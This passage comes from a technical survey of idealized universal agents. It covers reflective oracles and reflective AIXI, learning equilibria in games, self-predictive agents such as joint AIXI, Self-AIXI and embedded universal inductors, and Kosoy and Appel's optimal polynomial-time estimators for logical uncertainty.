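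Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents that choose this way and know the game and each other's programs play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. Each agent treats the other players as part of its environment, so they need no special treatment.

Reflective AIXI meets the first requirement that AIXI fails, which is to include itself and its equals among its hypotheses. It can consider a world that contains a robot running a copy of its program, and can predict what the copy will do. It does much less to solve the anvil problem because, like AIXI, it still acts on its environment through a separate channel.

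### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that converges to one. The algorithm uses a fixed list of all queries. At stage $k$, it works with a table that answers the first $k$ queries with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It tests the table by running the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, using the table for the oracle's answers, and checking whether the outputs so far break either rule. If the table passes, the algorithm looks for a finer table that also answers the next query. If no such table passes, it goes back and changes earlier entries.

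Some path through the tables never fails, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm can return to any given stage only finitely many times. Its entries therefore converge, and their limits form a reflective oracle. The search is impractical, because even a table with nine queries has up to about 20 million extensions to ten.

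With this oracle, reflective AIXI is limit-computable, whereas Leike and Hutter showed that ordinary AIXI is not. The oracle solves two problems that ordinary AIXI had. It settles ties between actions with a single randomized answer, and it fills in what comes next when a history ends.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle is not powerful enough to decide whether programs halt. Suppose some machine could decide halting reliably, whichever reflective oracle it was given. It could then also calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers to within one third without querying it. A machine could use this calculation to predict the oracle's answer to a question about the machine's own output, then deterministically do the opposite. But the oracle has to answer questions about such a machine at random, which is a contradiction. Because some answers are random, the oracle provides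 less information than its definition suggests.

### Learning in an unknown game

An agent that doesn't know its opponent's program has to learn what the opponent will do, and having a grain of truth is not always enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective AIXI agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. It could win all of them by always choosing heads, and the second could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent is almost sure at the start that any departure from its routine would bring a reward of zero forever. So neither ever departs from it, and neither learns the truth, even though both give the truth positive probability.

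Their positive result uses Thompson sampling, a method that explores more. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It does this for long enough to cover most of the future that it cares about, then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class of environments, then for any margin $\varepsilon>0$,

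$$P\bigl(\text{player } i\text{'s strategy is within } \varepsilon \text{ of its best response at time } t\bigr)\to 1$$

for every player $i$. The players therefore approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. The game can be any that a program can compute, including one long game that never repeats. With the limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too.

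The theorem assumes that each player has finitely many possible actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that players discount later rewards at a computable rate that keeps the total finite, and that all players use the same oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) add that the starting weights must sum to one and be computable to any chosen precision. Solomonoff's weights do not sum to one, so an agent that sampled from them would sometimes pick no hypothesis.

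The result also allows players to respond badly in situations that never come up, because they cannot learn about them. And a best response at time $t$ means the best from that point on. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, an agent that has already chosen hell satisfies the theorem, because every action is now equally good. Thompson sampling guarantees only that the agent eventually plays well from its current situation, which may be terrible because of its earlier exploration.

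### Bayesian players in a known game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns players who always take the action that is best given their beliefs and never explore for its own sake. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that reflective oracles immediately extend the theorem to a rich class of strategies, as long as every player knows the game and that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier paper neither constructed the right class of strategies nor proved the claim. They prove it and show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

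The game in their theorem is a repeated one. Everyone sees everyone's moves, and each player's reward depends only on the moves in the current round. Each player knows its own rewards but not how the others will play. The proof has three steps:

- A universal strategy ζ gives every strategy that a machine with the oracle can carry out at least some fixed share of its own probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that ζ is itself such a strategy. The difficulty is that its weights may sum to less than one, and their solution is a machine that asks the oracle for its own completed probabilities.
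- Each player believes that every opponent plays ζ. Its best response to ζ is also a strategy that a machine with the oracle can carry out.
- What each player really does is therefore something to which ζ gives weight, so every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies.

It follows that, with probability 1, the players eventually behave almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually choose heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often.

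This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomize, since some fixed action is always at least as good as a coin flip. In two of the older theorems, this fact is part of an argument that rational players cannot learn to predict each other. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, among other things, that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one whose moves the randomizing strategy always makes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class does not have this property. One of its strategies queries the oracle in round $t$ about what the $t$-th machine on a list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it makes a move that this contrary strategy never makes.

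Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued instead from small changes in the rewards. If nature adds a random real number to each reward, the two actions in matching pennies almost never have the same value. Rational players would then stop randomizing, and either could exploit the other after learning to predict its actions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games form a countable class, so arbitrary real numbers cannot be added to the rewards. They also note that the oracle can make the values exactly equal, because the players' beliefs include machines that sometimes run forever and the oracle decides how to fill in the missing probability.

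The reply is sound for any computable rewards, but it relies heavily on the oracle. The players randomize at exactly the right rate because this single object, fixed before the game starts, makes all their beliefs consistent with one another.

### What finite computing power would change

Wyeth and Hutter, in their work on AIXI's problems with embeddedness, stress that reflective AIXI has a stochastic anytime algorithm. One can stop the algorithm at any moment and get a provisional, partly random action, and these actions converge to what the ideal agent would do. This is an advantage over the original AIXI, for which no such algorithm exists. But the theory is still not a bounded one because, as with LIA, nobody can tell when the answers have become good, and the search for a reflective oracle may revise an entry however long it has run.

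Reflective AIXI also has no logical uncertainty about programs that halt. To find out whether the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7, it queries the oracle about a machine that computes the digit and outputs 1 if it is a 7. The oracle answers correctly in one step, however long the machine would take.

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, objected that they have no obvious bounded counterpart. An agent that runs every hypothesis up to a fixed length and running time, as AIXItl does, needs far more time than any single hypothesis. If the limits are 100 bits and a million steps, a hypothesis about an equally powerful agent would have only a million steps to predict the result of about $10^{36}$. A reflective oracle hides this difficulty because it instantly reports what even a much more powerful agent will do. A bounded theory would have to explain how a weak reasoner can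 say anything useful about a strong one.

The simplest bounded version is already in *Reflective Oracles*. It handles a finite list of $n$ queries about machines that each consult the oracle at most $B$ times, and only on queries from the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two possible moves. For example, ten queries about machines that make at most three calls each give a game with 70 players. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives a set of consistent answers, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can compute them. This oracle is computable, but someone has to list the queries in advance. An agent that uses it can consider only a short list of hypotheses instead of every program, so it loses the generality that made AIXI interesting.

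*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* keeps a general class of machines and limits their running time. Limiting each machine separately isn't enough, because a machine could run a long program for $n$ steps and, if the program had not finished, ask the oracle what the same machine would output if it were given $2^n$ steps. Writing $2^n$ takes only about $n$ digits. Starting from 10 steps, the first call allows 1,024 steps, and the second allows about $10^{308}$. Such a chain would eventually reveal the output of any program that halts. The paper therefore applies the first machine's time limit to every machine further down the chain. The oracle may answer anything about a machine that breaks the limit. Only finitely many queries are short enough to matter, so the oracle is computable.

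These oracles are still very powerful. Suppose we want to know whether a logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables can be made true. A machine can pick a combination of values at random and output 1 if it makes the formula true. If at least one combination works, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of at least $2^{-50}$, and otherwise it never outputs 1. A single query with a threshold of $2^{-51}$ separates the two cases. No known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time for formulas in general. The oracle also lets a fast machine solve problems that take a long time but little memory, by passing the unfinished work along a chain of queries.

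An agent within the time limit cannot compute such an oracle. If it could, it could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about its own output and then do the opposite, as in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The oracle therefore has to be slower than the machines that use it. The post describes about two hours of work, and one commenter thought its existence proof was not yet rigorous but would likely succeed. The post suggests that a reflective version of AIXItl is probably possible but does not construct one.

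*Bounded Oracle Induction* uses the same kind of oracle to rebuild something close to a logical inductor. The market's prices form a probability distribution over bit strings, and each trader divides one dollar among the strings it bets on. A trader that puts its whole dollar on a claim with a market probability of 25 percent gets back 4 dollars if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, the same as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents each. The market queries the oracle about its own distribution, and the oracle's consistency replaces LIA's search for prices.

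No trader that runs within the time limit and risks at most a dollar a day can exploit this market, but it is still a conjecture that the market has all the good properties of a logical inductor. The construction shows that the two theories share a mathematical core, but it moves the calculation into the oracle, which has to solve problems like the one with 50 variables.

A time-bounded oracle gives accurate answers about machines that run within its time limit, but its answers about other machines may be meaningless. *Towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes* considers another kind of oracle as a bounded analogue of reflective oracles, and finds one case too strong because it leaves no logical uncertainty about problems that take exponential time. A bounded reasoner needs something weaker that gives sensible probabilities for calculations the reasoner cannot carry out.

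### One oracle for everyone

All the results about games assume that the players consult the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and their answers can differ. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. By the same calculation as for matching pennies, an oracle can be consistent in three ways. It can send both drivers to the left, send both to the right, or make each choose at random. In the last case they crash half the time, because the oracle's answers to separate calls are independent.

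The drivers' programs and beliefs don't determine which of these happens. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, so the oracle selects the equilibrium. If one driver's oracle favoured the left and the other's favoured the right, each driver would correctly predict what agents with its own oracle do, but the cars would collide.

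Over many rounds, a driver could learn that the other always keeps right, since that is a simple pattern, but the convergence theorems would no longer apply in general. A player with a different oracle may behave in ways that no machine with the first oracle can reproduce, in which case the grain of truth is missing again. Oracles can differ extremely because, for a machine that never outputs anything, an oracle may fill in any probabilities, including ones that no algorithm can approximate. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle.

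The agents also cannot use the shared oracle to reach outcomes better than a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of BRIAs, cooperating yields 0.2 less than defecting, whatever the other player does. The machine that compares cooperating with defecting therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle returns 0 and both players defect. Even exact copies defect, because each evaluates its own move while holding the other's fixed. BRIAs, by contrast, can cooperate in this game. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* explores how players might account for how their own strategies affect which equilibrium the oracle selects.

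Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. But members of a culture learn their shared expectations, such as which side of the road to drive on, by watching each other, whereas in the theory agents share the oracle before they observe anything. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself, because the agent only has to agree with its own later decisions.

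## Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts (observations with rewards) but not its own actions. The most direct fix is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict all of it with a single universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, which partly motivated the development of reflective AIXI, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of joint AIXI.

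### One mixture for actions and percepts

Let $h$ be the history so far. After action $a$, joint AIXI gives the next percept $e$ the probability

$$\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

where $M$ is the universal semimeasure, and it plans ahead with these probabilities. In AIXI, a program gains weight only by predicting percepts. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and the next action is a 1 with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the agent takes action 1, the odds become nine to one in favour of the first program before any percept arrives.

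Wyeth and Hutter show that this can go wrong in a very simple environment, where the reward is always a copy of the action. Their argument runs as follows:

- AIXI's mixture includes the copying environment. If its weight is $2^{-50}$, the mixture gives at least $2^{-50}$ to any series of rewards that copies the actions, however long the series is.
- Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that in some sequences every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability that $M$ gives to the repeated bit does not converge to 1.
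- Read the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a reward. If the probability of the correct reward falls to 0.9 infinitely often, the product of all these probabilities goes to zero.

No constant factor can therefore make joint AIXI's mixture dominate AIXI's, and the usual guarantee of learning is lost.

The failure disappears if the agent rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to one. It then learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. So the probability missing from the original mixture belonged to programs that print the action and then nothing more, not to programs that print the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

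The negative result depends on worst-case actions. No program can generate them, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. Wyeth and Hutter consider them because joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from outside its hypotheses. They also describe a mixture that uses each program's predictions of percepts but reweights the programs by percepts alone. This mixture does dominate AIXI's, so the failure comes from letting actions change the weights.

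### An agent with a separate model of itself

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and another over policies, $\zeta$, which predicts its own behaviour. It chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$$

where $Q$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, and Self-AIXI's has only one. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

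An agent that plans only one step ahead can, in effect, come to plan many steps ahead. Its history contains many actions that improved on its predicted behaviour, so its self-model learns to predict such improvements. When the agent then improves by one step on predicted behaviour that already looks one step ahead, it is in effect looking two steps ahead, and so on.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under two main assumptions. One is that the self-model gives positive weight to the policy the agent follows, a condition known as a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that satisfies this condition. Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed such a set with reflective oracles, as have Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

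The other assumption limits the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's predicted behaviour after any action that the agent does not normally take. On average, this gap must be at most $1+c$ times the gap after the agent's usual action, for some fixed $c$ below $1/\gamma-1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$ for each cycle of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the gap after an unusual action can be at most about 11 percent larger than the gap after the usual one.

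This can fail on a machine with one button. Waiting gives a reward of 0.1 per cycle. A first press gives nothing, and a second press straight afterwards gives 1 and resets the machine. Always pressing would average 0.5 per cycle. But suppose the agent is almost sure that it would not follow a first press with a second. It then expects a press to lose the 0.1 from waiting and gain nothing, so it waits. If it did press once, it would press again for the immediate reward, but it never finds this out. "Always wait" and "wait, but follow a press with another" predict the same actions as long as it waits, so the true policy can keep its positive weight without that weight ever growing relative to the false policy's. With $\gamma=0.9$ and values measured as weighted averages of future rewards, the gap is about 0.37 after a wait and 0.43 after a press, an increase of 14 percent, which is just over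 the limit.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that reasonable sets of hypotheses meet the condition, apart from some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for Solomonoff's weights by showing that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal computer and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to the best policy. It is unclear whether such a specially chosen computer counts as exotic, because there is no accepted definition of a natural one.

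*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the condition by adding random exploration. The agent picks an action at random in a fixed share of cycles and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two actions and a share of 10 percent, it takes the best-looking action 95 percent of the time. At the button machine, it would sometimes press at random and then usually press again on purpose, so its self-model would become accurate. The paper proves that such an agent gets within a small margin of the best achievable value in the long run, but the agent also tries dangerous actions at random.

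Self-AIXI has one mixture over policies and another over environments. It updates the first only on its own actions and the second only on its percepts, so watching another robot with the same program doesn't change its beliefs about which policy it is running.

### Whole universes as hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google and with Hutter among them, give the agent a single set of hypotheses called universes. A universe $\lambda$ generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and it may contain other agents. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of universes:

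$$\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

From this mixture the agent can calculate $\rho(a\mid h)$, a prediction of its own next action, and $\rho(e\mid ha)$, a prediction of what it will perceive if it takes action $a$. To decide what to do, it replaces the first with a policy $\pi$ of its choice and keeps the second:

$$\rho^{\pi}(h)=\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\rho(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

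Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before cycle $k$. Meulemans and colleagues call the policy with the highest expected reward under $\rho^\pi$ the embedded best response.

The formula uses $\rho(e\mid ha)$ even if the agent is sure it won't take action $a$. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require $\rho$ to give every possible history a positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough. This avoids dividing by zero, but the conditional probability can still be badly wrong, as it was in the choice between five and ten dollars.

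Joint AIXI uses the same planning rule. The improvement lies in choosing a set of universes that includes the agent's own. Let $\upsilon$ be the true universe, agent included, and suppose that $\rho$ dominates it. Then, with probability 1,

$$D_\infty(\rho,\upsilon\mid h)\to 0$$

as the history grows, where $D_\infty$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\upsilon$ give to any future event. The agent comes to predict its own actions and those of other agents correctly, even while the others are still learning about it.

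The assumption is harder to meet for an embedded agent than for one outside its world. An embedded agent's policy depends on its starting weights and is also part of the universe it has to learn. If someone adds the true universe to the list, the weights change and the agent may behave differently, which would change the universe, so the true one may be missing again.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

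Beliefs that link the agent to its surroundings matter most when it meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy, with these rewards for the agent:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But two copies of the same agent will make the same choice, and both earn more if they cooperate than if they defect.

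Meulemans and colleagues analyze a version where the agents must learn that they are copies. The agents play many rounds, but each cares only about the current one, so neither has reason to fear later punishment. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other player runs the same program as itself, and probability $1-\alpha$ that the other's program is an independent draw from the same prior. The agents have identical beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

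Let $p$ be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against an independent player, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot 1=2p-1$$

and the agent cooperates once it is more than half sure that it faces a copy.

Matching moves raise $p$. Let $m_k$ be the share of the prior belonging to programs that would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against a player who also defects. If the players are copies, only one program has to fit the record, which has probability $m_k$. If they are independent, two programs have to fit it, which has probability $m_k^2$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

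$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $m_k$ is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds. Then $p$ rises from 0.20 to 0.33, then 0.45, then 0.56. The agents defect in the first three rounds and cooperate from the fourth round on. But if programs that always defect make up at least a quarter of the prior, $p$ never exceeds 0.5 and the agents defect forever.

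The calculation assumes evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's move, so a causal agent defects however large $p$ is. Reflective AIXI also holds the other player's move fixed and defects against its own copy.

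Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory suits an agent that intervenes in its world from outside. But an embedded agent's deliberation is an event in its universe, so ignoring what it reveals about similar agents loses information. They also object to causal decision theory on practical grounds, because current machine-learning models supply conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions.

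The first argument is convincing about prediction but less so about choice. A causal decision theorist can agree that cooperating would be evidence of a cooperative twin and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. Predicting one's own actions doesn't settle the matter, because one way of defining Self-AIXI's values makes it a one-step causal decision theorist, as Wyeth and colleagues point out. The agent cooperates if it uses the evidential rule and $\alpha$ is large enough.

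### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would keep their strategies if it changed its own. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture of universes, and each mixture correctly predicts what the players actually do. If the predictions are only accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the result is an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium.

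In a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves and knows their own rewards, players whose mixtures contain a grain of truth eventually play an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, for any $\varepsilon>0$.

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is an example. Suppose each player believes that both will cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both will defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Each player is then certain that if it defects, the other will too. It expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this belief matches what happens. The belief that the other player cooperates regardless also matches what happens, but it would make defecting the better choice. Both beliefs fit the same experience because they differ only about what would happen if a player defected, and neither player does.

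The embedded equilibrium is a stricter concept that replaces these private beliefs with a shared distribution over how the players' policies might be related. For example, if everyone knows that the players are copies, the distribution rules out them choosing different moves. If the distribution keeps the other players' policies fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, players who all start from the same mixture converge to behaviour close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

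The convergence result implies much less about agents that must learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. False beliefs about departures from a routine can trap these agents, as they trapped the reflective AIXI players in matching pennies. Embedded agents may also treat their own departure as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

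An agent that stands outside its world can also cooperate if its hypotheses are broad enough. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives probability $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its move. It starts to cooperate at the same threshold as the embedded agent, because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. The embedded agent behaves no better here, but its hypothesis is true and easier to justify in advance.

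### Why short programs favour similar agents

The justification is that the description of a universe with two copies of the agent has to specify the agent only once. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe that also contains a particular unrelated opponent, whose policy takes just as many bits, takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, the universe might take 1,010. Under Solomonoff's weights, the universe with the copy is then about $2^{990}$ times as probable as the one with the unrelated opponent.

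Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the universe that combines them, $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with that policy, $w(\nu)$ is defined in the same way, and $K$ is the length of the shortest description. The approximation leaves out a constant. In the example, $S$ is about 990 bits. If it is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like one that stands outside its world.

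They prove that whichever universal computer sets Solomonoff's weights, the weights link some policies to some environments, with $S$ as large as one likes. To show this, they construct a policy and an environment around the same long subroutine, which the shortest description of their universe contains only once. The usual bound on total prediction error is also lower in such a universe, proportional to 1,010 bits in the example instead of 2,000. These are only upper bounds, but linked beliefs never predict worse than separate ones when averaged over the agent's prior.

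Meulemans and colleagues conclude that a preference for short programs supports a large $\alpha$ and therefore cooperation between copies. This seems premature, because the factor of $2^{990}$ compares a copy with only one stranger, while $\alpha$ depends on the combined weight of all strangers, and there are up to $2^{1000}$ of the same length. The program that always defects is also very short, so it may well keep $m_k$ above the threshold. The argument works better after two players have made the same complicated series of moves, which independent programs would rarely do.

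### The reflective universal inductor

No ordinary program generates the agent's own universe. Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions to this problem. The first extends reflective oracles from environments to whole universes. The second is a new kind of oracle that answers questions about a single predictor instead of arbitrary machines.

A question to the new oracle consists of a bit $b$, a history $x$ and a threshold $q$, and asks whether $\rho(b\mid x)$ is greater than $q$. The predictor $\rho$ is itself a mixture of machines that can ask such questions:

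$$\rho(x)=\sum_{T} w_T\,\lambda_T^{O}(x)$$

Here $\lambda_T^O(x)$ is the probability that machine $T$, using the oracle $O$, prints a string that begins with $x$. The oracle must answer yes if the queried probability is above the threshold and no if it is below, and it may randomize if they are equal. If all its answers follow these rules, $\rho$ is a reflective universal inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists for any starting weights that a program can approximate from below.

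Suppose one machine queries the oracle on whether $\rho$ gives the next bit a probability above one half of being a 1, and then prints the opposite of the answer. Suppose also that the machine's current weight is 0.9, and that the other machines contribute 0.06 to the probability of a 1 regardless of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would print a 0 and $\rho$'s probability of a 1 would be 0.06. If it always answered no, the probability would be 0.96. Both answers would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes with probability about 0.511, so the machine prints a 1 with probability about 0.489 and $\rho$ gives a 1 a probability of exactly one half.

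When a machine runs forever, the new inductor leaves out the missing probability, as Solomonoff's mixture does, whereas a reflective oracle would fill it in. But all agents that use the inductor must have the same starting weights, while a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different ones. For each bit it prints, a machine must also fix a maximum number of queries before making the first, so an agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead, with limited precision. Agents that gradually look further ahead and calculate more precisely are still among their own hypotheses and still converge to approximate subjective equilibria.

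The reflective universal inductor predicts strings of bits and can be part of the worlds it predicts, but only with the help of an oracle. Like reflective AIXI, it has no logical uncertainty about programs that halt. It has little in common with a logical inductor, which is a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences.

No program can compute the reflective universal inductor. The proof for Solomonoff's mixture applies here because $\rho$ also gives a fixed share of its probability to the output of every program. Leike and colleagues found an algorithm whose approximations converge to a reflective oracle. The existence theorem for the new oracle does not by itself provide such an algorithm or settle whether a given set of weights has more than one inductor. As with reflective oracles, every agent has to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call the result "precomputed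 consistency" and hope that later work can do without it.

### Actions are not hardware

A universe may produce the agent's actions either by simulating the computer inside a robot or by following a rule that prints the same actions without any computer. The agent can tell these two cases apart only by what it does and perceives.

This still gives it a better chance than AIXI of understanding that the anvil would stop it. Because one program generates the agent and everything around it, a universe in which anvils stop every computer might be simpler than one in which they stop every computer except the agent's. A universe can also end, and Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. AIXI's programs can stop too, but none of them generates AIXI's actions, so no general rule about computers can apply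 to AIXI.

The planning rule undoes some of this progress. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure that a blow would leave its robot able only to turn left. It considers a plan in which the robot takes the blow and then turns right. A damaged robot couldn't turn right, so when the agent evaluates this plan, it excludes every universe in which the blow did damage and expects the rewards of an undamaged robot. The rule replaces the agent's prediction of its later actions with its plan and then treats the plan as evidence. A one-step planner would avoid this mistake because it uses its self-model to predict what it will do after the blow, but such a planner can wait at the button machine forever.

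The agents also have no model of their own limits. They remember their whole history, update their beliefs exactly and have unlimited time to compute. Since they are uncomputable, no physical computer can run one, and nothing in the theory represents a faster processor or a full memory. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision algorithm, and Wyeth and Hutter raise a similar question about self-improvement in reflective AIXI.

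Meulemans and colleagues compare their mixture of universes to foundation models, large neural networks that can learn to predict both their own outputs and their inputs. They expect any practical approximation of this kind to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and nobody has shown how much of the theory's accuracy would remain if it did.

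## Optimal polynomial-time estimators: expected values for hard computations

An agent with a reflective oracle learns the output of any halting program in one step, so it never has to guess what a long computation will produce. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators studies a reasoner who must make such guesses within a time limit. The theory does not involve agents, rewards or oracles. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) defines the best probability such a reasoner could give. MIRI presented the work, in *New paper* (2016), as a framework for logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction had addressed earlier that year.

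### Questions drawn at random

Kosoy and Appel begin with a bet about a passing car's plate number, 7614829. A friend offers you ten to one that it is composite. You can't test it in your head, but you know that about one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. You can also see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to a little over 20 percent, so you take the bet. You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but the bet was still a good one.

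The 20 percent makes sense as a frequency if the plate is a random draw from many similar plates. Researchers in average-case complexity, a branch of computer science, treat hard problems this way. They fix a probability distribution over inputs for each problem size and study how an algorithm does on a typical draw, rather than on its worst input, as is usual in complexity theory. A problem can therefore be easy on average even if a few of its inputs are extremely hard.

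Earlier work on logical uncertainty mostly assigned probabilities to sentences of formal logic, but Kosoy and Appel doubt that every sentence should have one. A bet on the license plate can be settled in a known amount of time, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) might never be settled, and even a proof would settle it only for someone who trusts the axioms. Their theory therefore represents a question as a string of bits and its answer as a number, without using axioms or proofs.

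### The definition

For each problem size $n$, let $D_n$ be a probability distribution over inputs $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or more generally any number within fixed limits. An estimator $P$ is an algorithm that takes $n$ and $x$ and returns a number in a time polynomial in $n$. It is optimal if for every other polynomial-time algorithm $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_n}\bigl[(P(n,x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_n}\bigl[(Q(n,x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon(n)$$

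Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random inputs of size $n$, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/n^d$ for every $d$. It may depend on the rival $Q$. Kosoy and Appel also consider looser standards for $\varepsilon$, which matter for their existence theorems. They allow the algorithms to flip coins.

Squared error rewards honest probabilities. If a share $p$ of some indistinguishable questions have the answer yes, and an estimator returns $q$ for all of them, its average squared error is

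$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. The same holds for answers that are not just 0 or 1, where the best single reply is their average.

Ordinary expected values behave the same way. If someone knows only part of $x$, then among all functions of what they know, the one with the lowest expected squared error is the average of $f$ over all inputs that fit that knowledge. Kosoy and Appel replace functions of what the reasoner knows with functions the reasoner has time to compute. Here the input contains everything needed to find the answer, and the reasoner lacks only the time to compute it.

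The license plate example falls outside the theory as presented. Primality can be tested in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator must be almost certain, for almost every number, whether it is prime. The estimators could give the 20 percent only if they were allowed much less computation.

### A bit that looks random on half the inputs

In most cases nobody can prove that an estimator is optimal, because this requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better. Kosoy and Appel get an exception from cryptography by assuming that there is a one-way function $h$ that never gives two inputs the same output. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces $h(x)$, except with negligible probability.

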